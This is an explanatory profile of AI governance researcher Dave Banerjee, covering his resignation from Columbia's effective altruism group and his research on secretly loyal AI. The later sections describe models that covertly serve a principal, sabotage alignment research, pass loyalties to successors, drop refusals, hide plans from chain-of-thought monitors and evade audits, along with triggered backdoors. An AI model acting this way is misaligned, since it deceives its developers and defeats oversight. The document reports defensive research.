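# Dave Banerjee: from leading Columbia's effective altruism group to AI governance research

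## Who is Dave Banerjee, and how did he reach AI governance research?

Dave Banerjee is a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a nonpartisan think tank that writes policy research on advanced AI, national security and geopolitics. He studies how to keep AI systems secure and how to stop AI from concentrating power in a few hands. He also mentors at MATS, a programme that pairs research fellows with people already working on AI safety. He and Onni Aarne, an IAPS colleague, run a stream of projects there on how checks and balances can survive once governments rely on powerful AI.

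Banerjee has a background in computer security. He took a degree in computer science at Columbia University, worked as a security engineer at a hedge fund, and went through several short programmes that prepare people for research on AI. As a student, he led Columbia's effective altruism group. He resigned in 2023 and publicly criticised the way such groups steer students towards AI safety, but he later went into AI governance research himself.

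### Basic concepts

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Some members donate to charities they judge unusually effective, and others choose careers based on how much good they expect to do.

Cause prioritisation means deciding which problems most deserve one's time or money. In *Long-Term Commitment*, a 2023 article for the Columbia student magazine *The Blue and White*, Dames describes a meeting of the campus group where the letters I, T and N were written on a whiteboard. They stand for importance (how much is at stake in a problem), tractability (how far extra effort would help) and neglectedness (how few people are already working on it). In a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Banerjee answered "90% disagree" to the claim that one can rationally prioritise between causes without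 engaging deeply with philosophical issues. He cited population axiology, the theory of how to rank outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, and how greatly moral views about wild animals affect the result.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Banerjee made a weaker claim to Dames, that "perhaps beings that have yet to exist also have moral value", which a person can accept while still putting present suffering first. Dames accordingly called him "at least sympathetic" to longtermism, and reported that he found it hard to weigh risks to humanity's survival against the suffering of farmed animals.

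AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, by technical or other means. AI governance is the work of studying and designing the rules, institutions and practices that steer how people build and use AI. Much of Banerjee's training was in technical AI governance, where the two fields overlap. ERA, a Cambridge fellowship programme where he later worked, describes technical AI governance as the study of how the technology itself can make governance more precise and easier to enforce, for example through audits or chips that let a regulator verify how their owners use them.

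An AI is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend and that nobody planted. Banerjee's 2026 post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* treats misalignment as emerging from training, unlike a secret loyalty, which somebody has to instil on purpose.

### Columbia, and the group he led

Banerjee has a BA in computer science. According to MATS, he focused on cryptography, machine learning and reverse engineering (working out how a finished program or device functions) during the degree. His Forum profile gives December 2024 as his graduation date. Dames lists him in the class of 2025, so he probably finished a semester early.

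Dames names Banerjee as president of the student group Columbia Effective Altruism. Banerjee announced his resignation on the Forum on 4 August 2023, in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (Banerjee, 2023). He wrote there that he had joined the group's introductory course in the spring of his first year, became president some months later and served for a year. He gives no dates for his presidency, but a student in the class of 2025 would normally have started in autumn 2021, which suggests he was president from roughly mid-2022 to mid-2023.

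The Columbia AI Alignment Club, a separate group that is easy to confuse with Columbia Effective Altruism, supports undergraduate and graduate research on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It also runs a semester-long reading group with a machine learning track and a policy track. Banerjee isn't named as an organiser on the club's page, in Dames's article or in his own profiles. Columbia Effective Altruism had its own AI Safety Program, but Dames names another student as its co-vice-president.

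Banerjee was not heading for a career in AI when he resigned. He wrote in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* that he did not prioritise AI safety and might not be a longtermist, and that he would spend the next year on his own cause prioritisation and on building general skills. He accepted that AI safety might be the most important problem of the time, but objected to how students came to believe it. By the end of April 2025, less than 21 months later, he was taking a course that trains engineers for AI safety. His profiles give no date or reason for his change of mind.

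### From security engineering to policy research

On his Forum profile, Banerjee mentions his job as a security engineer but not the name of the hedge fund or the years he worked there. He also lists a position as a research assistant in hardware security through SPAR, a programme that matches students and early-career professionals with mentors for a first research project. SPAR describes itself as virtual, part-time and voluntary. Participants work 5 to 20 hours a week for three months and submit a midterm and a final report to their mentor. SPAR's AI security topics include preventing the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and hardware-enabled governance, which uses features of AI chips to check or enforce rules. Banerjee's project evidently fell in or near this area. He does not say which round he joined. One ran from 10 February to 17 May 2025, but SPAR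 has held others, and he could have taken part while still at Columbia.

Banerjee names ARENA 5.0 as his next programme, which ran from 28 April to 30 May 2025, according to the *ARENA 5.0 Impact Report*. ARENA teaches machine learning engineering to people who want to do technical AI safety work. The course opened with an optional week on the fundamentals of neural networks, then covered transformers (the design behind today's language models) and mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out what a network computes internally). The organisers measure success largely by jobs. Some participants arrived with an offer, and by the end another 19 were applying, or planning to apply, for full-time roles in technical AI safety. Unlike the alumni cited in the *ARENA 7.0 Call for Applicants*, who became safety engineers at research organisations and at the UK's AI Security Institute, Banerjee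 went into policy.

His first listed programme devoted to governance is the summer fellowship at GovAI, a research organisation founded to help humanity through the transition to advanced AI. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025* offers people new to the field three months to work on one AI governance research project of their choice, with a supervisor. Banerjee's profiles don't state his topic or year. The summer of 2025 would fit after ARENA, but an earlier summer is also possible.

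The IAPS fellowship had the most influence on what Banerjee now studies. It is a funded three-month programme in which fellows from varied professional backgrounds learn practical policy work under a mentor. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* describes a research track on which fellows scope a question in the first weeks, then lead the analysis and writing, and aim for something publishable. Banerjee's fellowship produced a report, *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), about assurance that nobody has secretly tampered with an AI system. Banerjee and Aarne thank Ashwin Acharya in the acknowledgements for encouraging them to begin research in this area. The subject suited a security engineer because integrity is one of the three classic aims of information security, along with confidentiality and availability, and the report extends that scheme from ordinary computer systems to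 AI models.

IAPS does not say which cohort he belonged to, but it was very likely the 2025 one. That year's fellowship was scheduled to run from 1 September to 21 November, according to *Applications are now open for the fully-funded IAPS AI Policy Fellowship 2025*, a notice on the scholarships site Opportunities for Everyone. Banerjee published *Secretly loyal AIs* (2025), his first long post on the subject, on the discussion site LessWrong on 1 November, three weeks before the scheduled end. By December his Forum profile listed him as IAPS staff.

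Alongside the IAPS post, Banerjee worked as a research manager in ERA's technical AI governance stream. ERA brings aspiring researchers to Cambridge for ten paid weeks to work on catastrophic AI risk. *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027* offers tracks in AI governance, technical AI governance and technical AI safety. The job listing *AI Research Managers, Technical, Governance, or Technical AI Governance* describes the research manager's job as leading and mentoring the fellows. The role is part-time and open to early- and mid-career researchers. Banerjee was helping to run such a programme within about a year of taking part in ARENA.

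By August 2026 MATS listed Banerjee as a mentor, though his page there gives no dates for a cohort. Each fellow in his stream has one to two hours of individual meetings a week, usually writes a public report and sometimes deals directly with policymakers. He asks applicants for strong conceptual reasoning, good organisation and strong writing or the potential for it, but he does not ask for a technical degree.

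Banerjee left the effective altruism community in 2023, but the field he then entered still shares many of its recruiting channels. ARENA and ERA both recruit on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the movement's website carried the ERA job listing.

### Where the profiles differ

Banerjee's public profiles date from different months and do not quite agree.

| Profile | As it stood in | Title at IAPS | Field of work | ERA post |
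|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee, EA Forum | December 2025 | Associate researcher | Power concentration, compute governance, AI security | Not mentioned |
| IAPS, staff page | February 2026 | Research associate | Compute policy team | Current |
| MATS, mentor profile | August 2026 | Research associate | Risks from extreme concentration of power | Past |
| IAPS, fellowship page | November 2026 | Researcher | Securing frontier AI, preventing AI-driven centralisation of power | Not mentioned |

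Banerjee's job titles seem to differ in wording, not rank. *AI Integrity*, a 2026 IAPS report, lists him as "Associate Researcher" on its title page, while the institute's staff page listed him as "Research Associate" in February 2026. "Researcher", on the fellowship page, may be a general description, since a separate MATS page for his stream of projects still gave his title as "Research Associate" in November 2026.

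If both pages were up to date, he left his ERA post between February and August 2026. It is less clear when he started. The Forum profile of December 2025 does not mention ERA, but it also omits the IAPS fellowship, so this is weak evidence that he had not yet begun.

Banerjee's interest in power concentration appears to have overlapped with his work on compute policy, which concerns the chips and data centres that AI runs on. The IAPS and MATS pages might suggest that he gave up compute policy to study power concentration, but his Forum profile listed power concentration first among his subjects two months before the IAPS page listed him on the compute team. Aarne's work has the same overlap. Aarne leads compute policy at IAPS, is best known for work on mechanisms built into AI chips, and is now setting up a workstream there on institutional resilience. Banerjee's MATS projects on checks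 and balances would fit that workstream, but neither IAPS nor MATS says that he has joined it.

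## What did he do as president of Columbia Effective Altruism, and why did he resign?

Banerjee led Columbia's group for a year and resigned because he thought groups like his drew students into AI safety without getting them to think it through. Nearly everything known about his presidency comes from his resignation post, *University EA Groups Need Fixing*. He warned readers that its tone was more aggressive than he had intended, which he attributed to disillusionment and a sense of betrayal.

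### From newcomer to president

In his first year Banerjee heard a rumour that Columbia Effective Altruism was a cult. Each week a friend who attended shared what he had learned, and Banerjee grew curious enough to apply for the spring round of the Arete Fellowship, the group's introductory course. Columbia EA (2025) advertised the autumn 2025 round as eight weekly discussion sessions, in sections of three to five students with one or two facilitators each. Banerjee loved the fellowship. He felt he had found people who wanted to improve the world, in contrast to what he called Columbia's "sellout culture".

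The organisers then told him about EA Global San Francisco, one of the movement's conferences, and a retreat for people who build longtermist communities. He got into both, and flew out three months after first getting involved. He enjoyed the conference, where he had about thirty one-to-one meetings. At the retreat he felt lost because people talked about ideas he knew nothing about, and he mostly nodded. He told himself not to change his views much after any one conversation, but almost everyone he met called AI safety the most important cause, and he came home a longtermist who agreed.

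He became president shortly afterwards. He decided that he "got duped" only after several months and a rereading of some well-known criticisms of the movement. He does not say how long he had been president by then.

He singles out two mistakes from that year. In the last week of an Arete course he was facilitating, he asked the five participants which problem they thought was most pressing. Two chose AI safety, two chose global health and one chose climate change. Neither of the two who chose AI safety had any background in AI, which he later took as a sign that something had gone wrong. At the time, he pushed those two to apply for conferences, workshops and the group's advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three.

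He also ran a retreat for newcomers from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the University of Pennsylvania, partly because he believed good organisers were supposed to hold retreats. He thought the social side went well. But he had not convinced anyone there to take EA seriously, and he felt he had failed, even though he knew winning converts wasn't meant to be the goal.

### Why students settle on AI safety

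Banerjee's main argument starts from his observation that the highly engaged members he knew had all settled on AI safety, with or without a background in AI, except for those who already cared deeply about animal welfare and those with strong training in biology, who went into biosecurity. He thought it unlikely that many of them had done rigorous cause prioritisation. He did not blame them much, because it is very hard and everyone has to defer to others on parts of it. But he worried that the movement put so much stress on choosing causes carefully when few members did so. He also doubted that many would openly admit they had taken their priorities from an organisation such as 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice.

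Part of his explanation is that he gained social standing at the retreat and later events by calling himself a longtermist who cared about AI safety, without having to give evidence. Once he doubted both positions, he had to justify himself. Newcomers therefore find it easier to agree than to disagree, regardless of how good the arguments are.

The other part is the introductory course, which Banerjee describes in a version he admits is exaggerated. The first three weeks cover the chance to do good, cost-effective charities and empathy for animals. The next three cover existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), longtermism and AI. In the seventh week students share their views, but the facilitator lectures anyone who criticises EA. In the eighth they hear about conferences and retreats. Students who were persuaded by weeks four to six stay, while those who preferred global health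 or animal welfare may wrongly conclude that the group has no place for them. Over time the membership narrows, and the group becomes what Banerjee calls a factory for people who work on existential risk.

This account mixes persuasion, which changes what a student believes, with selection, which only changes who stays. Banerjee concedes that he probably overestimates how much facilitators influence students, and that people mostly become highly engaged because their worldview was already close to EA's. If so, selection explains much of who becomes highly engaged. His own cohort is consistent with this: after the whole course, three of the five students still preferred other causes, and Banerjee then gave his time to the two who didn't. His best evidence for persuasion is a single case, his own change of mind in San Francisco. An organiser would need to know what students believed before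 the course and what happened to those who left to separate the two effects, and Banerjee gives no figures for either.

As remedies, he suggested writing fellowships, in which members would work through their own cause prioritisation on paper, and he wanted experienced members to ask newcomers more often why they take AI safety seriously. These would help a student who had adopted a view too quickly, but would do little for one who liked global health and never heard from the organisers again.

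Several people who replied on the Forum criticized the example of the cohort. One wrote that two students out of five was not strong evidence of groupthink, and that a better test was whether they could explain their reasons in their own words. Another asked whether people also need a background in climate science before they may put climate change first. Banerjee had anticipated this, saying that mainstream causes start with a higher prior, meaning they are more plausible before anyone looks at the arguments. The commenter replied that this defers to wider society. The objection to the example is a good one, because a student can follow the basic case for AI safety without technical training, and Banerjee does not report whether his two students could explain it.

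Another commenter argued that AI safety ought to dominate the movement if it is where people can do the most good. Banerjee had already accepted that it might be the most important problem of the time, but his complaint holds even if it is, because students can reach a true conclusion for bad reasons. Someone who replied put his point more precisely than he had, writing that the groups present EA as an open question but in practice steer participants towards approved answers.

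It is less clear who does the steering. Some commenters remembered senior people in the movement pressing them hard on why they worried about AI, and one suspected that it was student leaders who let weak reasons pass. Jessica McCurdy led the university groups team at the time for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports EA groups around the world. She shared Banerjee's worry about how groups reason. Writing for herself rather than for CEA, she said her team most often declined to support a group because its organisers agreed with the ideas without understanding them. She admitted that this screening lets some people through by mistake.

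Participants in CEA's online introductory course have no campus group to impress, and one facilitator has seen some go on to AI safety, others to climate change or biological risks, and others to founding charities. A CEA employee who worked on the online programme guessed that much of the problem came from how people behave around one another, not from the reading list. These are anecdotes too, but they fit Banerjee's view that social pressure matters.

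### How far Columbia's case reaches

Banerjee wrote about university groups in general, but his direct knowledge was of Columbia. He knew about other groups from conversations with organisers at selective American universities, and did not claim to have a complete picture. An organiser at the University of Waterloo in Canada recognised none of the problems and suggested "Columbia EA Needs Fixing" as a more accurate title. But the Waterloo group ran no introductory fellowship and paid nobody. Banerjee was criticising both practices, so the group's good experience does not show that groups with both are healthy.

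Some commenters on Banerjee's post recognised the problem he described. One had helped restart a club at another university, then left because members would not engage with criticism of AI safety. This commenter felt sure of getting funding by pretending to prioritise AI safety, but refused to do so. Commenters are self-selected, so their replies can show that the problem existed elsewhere but not how common it was.

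### Retreats and confident claims

Banerjee's second argument is that retreats weaken people's "epistemic immune system", his term for the ability to resist a bad argument. Newcomers are in an unfamiliar place, where disagreeing with the organisers would draw attention to them. For days, they hear confident people make claims about subjects they have never studied. They have no time to read the counterarguments, because the point of the retreat is to meet people, so they trust the others by default. Checking the claims afterwards is hard because the claims already seem likely by then.

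He was also wary of urging new members to "take ideas seriously", which in the community means noticing when a new idea should have major consequences. He quoted the blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks this is the wrong strategy for almost everyone and should be the last reasoning skill a person learns.

One commenter who had worked with CFAR, an organisation that ran workshops on rational thinking, supported the mechanism. The workshops deliberately used an intense atmosphere to make participants open to changing their minds. The commenter thought this was inherently risky, but said the staff used it to teach methods of thinking and never to promote a cause, even though many of them were convinced that existential risk needed to be reduced. The commenter became much less supportive of continuing university recruitment in its existing form after hearing that student retreats used the same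 atmosphere to win people over to a cause.

McCurdy apologised for Banerjee's experience because he had attended one of CEA's own events, but she disputed his explanation. She argued that retreats give people time they don't have in daily life to consider big ideas, and let them meet others who have acted on those ideas. She agreed that participants should have other communities to go back to. Her own early retreats had been intense and often left her feeling that she did not belong, but she did not regret them.

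The San Francisco retreat changed Banerjee's priorities within days, while the one he ran himself convinced nobody. In San Francisco he was a newcomer among people who mostly agreed with one another, whereas all the participants at his own retreat were new, so who attends may matter more than the format. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) still funds some retreats, and its *Group Support Grants* cover up to $150 a person for two nights, at most once a semester. CEA is stricter about retreats than about other expenses, but the reasons it gives are that they cost more and are harder to organise.

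### Pay for student organisers

Banerjee's third argument was about organisers' pay. He called his own "outrageous" but did not state the amount. He found it strange to be paid for running a student club when other students do it for nothing, and he expected a hostile article if the campus newspaper found out. He also thought the money achieved little. It had not made him take the role more seriously, he doubted that other organisers worked much longer because of it, and most of them came from wealthy families.

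The money came from outside funders rather than the club. Organisers applied individually, chiefly to the University Organizer Fellowship at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. According to one reply, the fellowship's rates for American undergraduates in 2023 were $45,000 to $80,000 a year for full-time work, reduced in proportion for part-timers. That is about $22 to $40 an hour over a 2,000-hour year. On a later version of its page, Open Philanthropy listed $21 to $27 an hour and noted that most recipients worked 15 hours a week or less. For comparison, a former Haverford College student recalled that the one club there with paid leaders gave them $9 or $10 an hour.

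Banerjee proposed paying only organisers who needed the money. Failing that, he wanted pay to depend on the results of the funder's exit survey. If pay had helped somewhat, he thought the rate should fall to about $15 an hour, though he admitted that figure was a guess. If it had made little or no difference, he thought the payments should stop.

An organiser at another university reported the opposite experience. Before the funding, running the group had felt like a distraction from more important things. Afterwards, the organiser at least doubled their hours on it and felt more responsible for doing it well. Another commenter warned that students who expect better funding for promoting AI safety may slowly come to believe in it, because arguing for something one doubts is uncomfortable. Banerjee had not mentioned this danger.

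*Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* (Rose, 2024) summarised better evidence from surveys of funded organisers. On average, organisers said that pay had raised their motivation, effectiveness and hours by a substantive but not enormous amount, and some could not have organised without it. They also said that other students often had a mildly to moderately negative view of the payments, or that they avoided mentioning the payments because they worried about how it would look. Banerjee was therefore largely right about how the payments looked, but he underestimated their effect on organisers' work.

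By his own rule, that result meant that pay should be lower. Open Philanthropy went further and closed its stipends to new undergraduate applicants from both EA and AI safety groups after 31 December 2024. Rose called it a difficult decision and said students who already have to defend unusual ideas should not have to defend their pay too. Rose does not mention Banerjee, and there is no sign that his post led to the change.

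Need-based pay did not replace the stipends, although the case for it came up again. Commenting on a companion announcement from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a student who had started a group with the help of a grant warned that organising could become an activity for the well-off. Another commenter guessed that few applicants had depended on the money. CEA promised to look into paying part-time organisers, but its group grants now exclude stipends and salaries, and it refers groups that want them to other funders. McCurdy had told Banerjee in 2023 that she was sympathetic to need-based pay but that financial need was hard to track.

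### Should AI safety have its own groups?

William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of EA's founders, wrote the most prominent reply to Banerjee. MacAskill had also felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, and feared that his views would be very different if he had moved in other circles. He suggested that local groups go wrong partly because it is easier to count new AI safety researchers than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. He mainly proposed that AI safety become a separate movement, so that EA could go back to asking how to do the most good, with several possible answers. He wanted much more money and effort to go into AI safety, but thought it would be a major loss if the cause ended up "eating EA".

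One commenter shared the concern but opposed separating AI safety from EA. This commenter had come to AI safety through EA's principles and argued that people who do so belong in the movement, that pushing their work outside it would betray those principles, and that it would be better to keep teaching the fundamentals. Another worried that separate groups would each have even less variety of opinion, while under the existing arrangement people with different priorities at least met at the same conferences. Supporters of a split expected many people to attend both.

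A split would address only part of Banerjee's complaint. A club that called itself an AI safety club would not mislead students about its purpose, but its members could still reward agreement and defer to confident people.

Support and funding for AI safety and EA groups did separate over the following years. In April 2024 CEA was seeking a co-founder for an independent organisation to take over its support for AI safety student groups. At the end of that year Open Philanthropy handed its funding of EA groups to CEA and kept its funding of AI safety groups. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* announced a later programme of funding and mentorship that accepts only groups focused on AI safety or policy and refers EA groups to CEA. In 2025 MacAskill observed that AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups on campuses. By then he wanted EA to take up neglected questions about advanced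 AI beyond the usual safety work, including the concentration of power, which Banerjee now studies.

Columbia has both kinds of group, but the EA group, then abbreviated CUEA, once ran its own AI safety reading group, with four weeks of reading followed by four weeks of project work. The syllabus is undated, but its newest readings are from 2022 and it presents GPT-3 as a modern system, so the organisers probably wrote it that year, around the time Banerjee became president. They promised arguments for and against the importance of AI safety, but made the most openly sceptical readings optional.

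The separate Columbia AI Alignment Club (CAIAC) has its own reading group, and in April 2025 the club thanked ten facilitators for eight weeks of discussions. The EA group was still active that autumn, when it was recruiting for Arete. Its application form asked students to describe a conversation that had changed their mind on something important.

### Later comments on the Forum

When he resigned, Banerjee did not know whether he would rejoin the community, but he planned to keep spending time with Columbia's organisers. He has since commented occasionally on the Forum. In the poll on cause prioritisation, he called population axiology "a major crux". This fits his 2023 complaint, since a student who simply adopts a group's priorities also adopts its assumptions about the value of adding lives to the world, perhaps without noticing.

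In another poll he disagreed, at 70%, with the statement that morality is objective. He said the most convincing theory of ethics was emotivism, roughly the view that moral judgements express feelings rather than state facts. He also asked people who had downvoted a post to explain why, and suggested that those who only disagreed with its conclusion should use the Forum's separate disagreement vote. His profile showed only four comments in December 2025. They show that he still takes part in some of the movement's debates, but not that he has rejoined it.

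## What is a secretly loyal AI, and when does he think it becomes dangerous?

A secretly loyal AI advances the interests of one actor, its principal, without the knowledge of others who have a legitimate say over it, including its developer. The principal could be a state, a company or a single executive. Banerjee gives roughly this definition in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, posted on 20 May 2026. He argues there that secret loyalties will probably become a serious risk within a few years.

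### Where the idea comes from

Girish Sastry supervised the project behind Banerjee's earlier post on the subject, from November 2025. The project may have been part of Banerjee's GovAI summer fellowship, but he does not name the programme. He drew heavily on *AI-enabled coups*, a report by Forethought, which researches the transition to very advanced AI. Forethought describes three ways in which such AI could make coups easier. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only that leader, removing the need for human supporters. The head of an AI project could build systems with a secret loyalty, such as military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. Or a few senior people could keep superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking to themselves.

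Banerjee focused on secret loyalties. He surveyed the ways someone might instil one in an AI, along with countermeasures, and concluded that secret loyalty was "one of the most plausible paths to an AI-enabled coup". But he was optimistic at the time, and called the problem "very tractable".

### What counts as a secret loyalty

Banerjee's definition in the 2025 post excludes accidental misalignment and any model whose allegiance outsiders can see and check. It also excludes "helpful-only" models, which follow the instructions of whoever is using them, because they have no lasting preference for any particular actor.

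*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026), which Banerjee co-wrote, argues that regulation, market pressure and public scrutiny may be enough to restrain an open loyalty, such as one written into a developer's published rules for its model. It argues that a secret loyalty needs technical defences because it is meant to escape that kind of scrutiny.

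Secret loyalty can be hard to distinguish from unintended favouritism. In July 2025, for example, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, Grok 4 was not secretly loyal, because a secret loyalty is by definition instilled on purpose. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues' summary of their paper, uses the case only to illustrate what undisclosed favouritism can look like in a product people already use.

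Banerjee's definition of a secretly loyal AI has varied. In 2025 he excluded models that become helpful-only when someone enters a password, but in May 2026 he listed them as "a related example" of what worries him. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne reserve "secret loyalty" for the most sophisticated attacks, in which a model schemes for its principal without needing a trigger, and treat simple triggered backdoors as a separate, lesser problem. The joint paper uses the term for both. The distinction matters for the evidence because researchers have so far tested simple backdoors, while Banerjee mostly fears the sophisticated attacks.

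### Two scales

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties on two scales, which Banerjee uses in his post. Activation breadth is the range of conditions in which the model acts on the loyalty. Action breadth is the extent to which the model chooses its own actions instead of carrying out one fixed in advance.

A recipe assistant, for example, could be secretly loyal to a biscuit company. At the narrow end of both scales, it would recommend the company's ginger biscuits whenever someone asked how to make a cheesecake base, and otherwise behave normally. At the broad end of both, it would look for chances to help the company in every conversation and decide for itself how to do so. It might suggest the factory tour to a family planning a day out, or find fault with a rival's packaging when a design student asked for comments.

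A loyalty can also be narrow on one scale and broad on the other. Banerjee is most concerned about loyalties that are broad on at least one. A model might be loyal only in certain situations but use its own judgement about how to act in them. His example is an AI that sabotages alignment research when it recognises that it is doing such research, and makes sure its successor inherits the loyalty. Another model might always be loyal but limited in what it does, such as dropping its usual refusals when a task would benefit the principal. A model whose loyalty is broad on both scales would take any helpful action, in any situation, that it judged unlikely to be caught.

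Nobody has shown that such broad loyalties are possible. Lamerton and Roger built models of three sizes that favour a principal under specific conditions (*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, 2026). Kwon and colleagues leave open whether current methods could produce a model that decides for itself when to act or what to do.

### The people working on it

Banerjee wrote the joint paper with eleven others, and it appeared at a workshop on technical AI governance at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives the full author list, with Joe Kwon first and Banerjee fourth. The summary on LessWrong came out a week before Banerjee's own post. Kwon's author page there lists ten names for the summary, including Banerjee's but not Matteo Pistillo's or Markus Anderljung's, which are on the conference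 version. The "research agenda" and the conference paper are the same work, since Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* announces the conference paper under the agenda's title.

The author lists do not show who contributed what, but Kwon and Alfie Lamerton seem to lead the technical side. Kwon published five posts on secret loyalties in February 2026, before the paper came out. He and Lamerton, who founded a research organisation on the concentration of power, run a project stream on secret loyalties at MATS, where Banerjee also mentors. According to MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, their fellows build secretly loyal models for study and test ways to detect them. In July 2026, Apart Research held a weekend hackathon inspired by the paper, as a participant recalls in *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*.

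Building such models on purpose could help attackers as well as defenders, and a reader of the LessWrong summary objected that the work looked "very dual use". One author, giving a personal view, agreed, but thought researchers could publish what they learned from such models without explaining how they had made them. The author wanted defences to be mature before real attacks came and saw no way to get there except by testing them on artificial examples.

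### Can a language model be loyal?

A reader of Banerjee's May post asked him for a working definition of "loyalty" and whether the word referred to the trained model or to the instructions an app gives it. The reader argued that the word was a poor fit because applications built on language models lack the continuity of a human life. A chatbot, for example, may begin each conversation with no memory of the last.

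The joint paper's definition avoids most of this difficulty because it does not require anything like a feeling of allegiance. A model meets the definition if somebody caused it to favour a particular actor and this is undisclosed. A tendency in the trained model can reappear in every conversation even if the model remembers none of them. Kwon and colleagues suggest measuring the tendency by comparing how the model treats the suspected principal with how it treats similar actors. In the biscuit example, an auditor would ask the same questions about several companies of the same size and look for one that always did better.

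The comparison works less well for the loyalties Banerjee fears most, because a model that waits for an important opportunity might treat every company alike in the test. Looking inside the model might help, but Kwon and colleagues warn that it may be hard to tell loyalty to someone from ordinary knowledge about them. Auditors can detect secret loyalties in principle, but they do not yet have a dependable test.

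### Three conditions for catastrophe

Banerjee thinks a secret loyalty could cause catastrophic harm only if the principal can train the loyalty as intended, the AI can conceal it, and the AI is capable enough and well enough placed to act on it.

He considers the loyalty condition met, or nearly so. The model has to understand what its principal wants, which he expects is already within reach, and it has to learn that aim rather than a distorted version of it. He gives the example of a model trained to nudge discussions of Korea towards Pyongyang's view, which comes to support authoritarian governments everywhere and so gives itself away. Something similar happened in an experiment he cites, in which researchers trained models only on examples of insecure code and the models became hostile in general, even asserting that AIs should enslave humans.

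Banerjee doubts that this will stop an attacker, because the loyalties that Lamerton and Roger and another group trained did not spill over into other behaviour. That is reasonable evidence for narrow loyalties but weaker evidence for broad ones, where the model has to work out for itself what would serve the principal in situations its training never covered, and could more easily get the aim wrong.

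Banerjee is least sure about concealment. Human sleeper agents can plan silently, write private notes and meet their contacts unobserved. Many AI models, however, reason in writing that their developers can read (a chain of thought). He compares this to a sleeper agent who always wears a brain-activity recorder while a team of people and AIs watches for suspicious thoughts. Developers can also deny the AI any private channel. But he expects monitoring to get harder as models get smarter, and thinks a superintelligent schemer might evade any safeguards.

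Ordinary questioning offers little protection even now. Lamerton and Roger had auditors examine their models using only the models' answers, and detection stayed low even when the auditors knew who the principal was.

The last condition is about what the AI can do and where people use it. Banerjee thinks any one of three abilities would be enough: automating AI research and development, superhuman persuasion, or control of robots or other physical systems. He calls the danger from persuasion "pretty speculative". He does not consider physical control speculative, but says it may take a long time to arrive.

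### Why automated AI research comes first

Banerjee worries most about AI research because he expects AI to automate it soonest and because, once models can train their successors, each can pass its loyalty to the next without further help from the attacker. He expects a secretly loyal AI to behave well for a long time and act only when it has enough leverage to seize power for its principal or make the principal's position permanent. An attacker would have little reason to move earlier, since a loyalty in a weaker model would probably disappear when the developer replaced that model.

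This threshold differs from persuasion and physical control, which are means of taking power, because training a successor only preserves the loyalty until such means exist. Automated research is therefore best read as the point when planting a loyalty becomes worthwhile. The harm could come later, though perhaps not much later, because Banerjee expects AI progress to be very fast by then.

He worries most about the leaders of AI companies, and about states, because of the access each would have at that moment. Senior executives and technical leads can reach the systems that train models, use helpful-only versions and get around security rules. They will also be among the last employees AI replaces, and once most other staff have gone, fewer colleagues will be there to notice what they do. Banerjee expects several states to have covert insiders at the leading companies by the time AI automates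 research. A state that subverted a widely used American model could gain a great deal of influence while the US remained largely unaware.

*AI Integrity* lists more possible attackers, including terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents, and opens with an imagined Chinese operation. The May post covers company leaders as much as foreign governments, which fits Forethought's concern about coups from within.

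### Has the timing held up?

In May, Banerjee wrote that all three conditions would probably hold "within the next few years". *AI Integrity* describes current models as not yet intelligent, independent or aware enough of their situation to scheme for an attacker. Later evidence on automated research suggests that the first threshold could come at the early end of his range.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They roughly mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In August even the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. A report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, changed their minds most.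 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the speed-up. An AI might be able to train a successor before it outperformed the best human researchers, so Banerjee's threshold could come earlier.

AI systems are already doing more of this work. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People at the leading companies still set the overall direction and decide whether to release a model, but they review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do there. As long as people make those decisions, a model cannot develop its successor entirely on its own, but they may not notice what it does during development.

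These sources are not fully independent of Banerjee, since Pistillo and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, co-wrote the paper on secret loyalties with him. But the METR estimate and Anthropic's figures come from elsewhere.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people are changing their views too quickly because of the METR report. Much of his argument doesn't affect Banerjee's timing, because he says the report is evidence about the automation of AI research, not about whether superintelligence will follow, and Banerjee's first threshold requires only the automation. But Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. This objection is relevant to Banerjee's timing because if AI has contributed less than METR supposes, it may also be further from doing the research alone.

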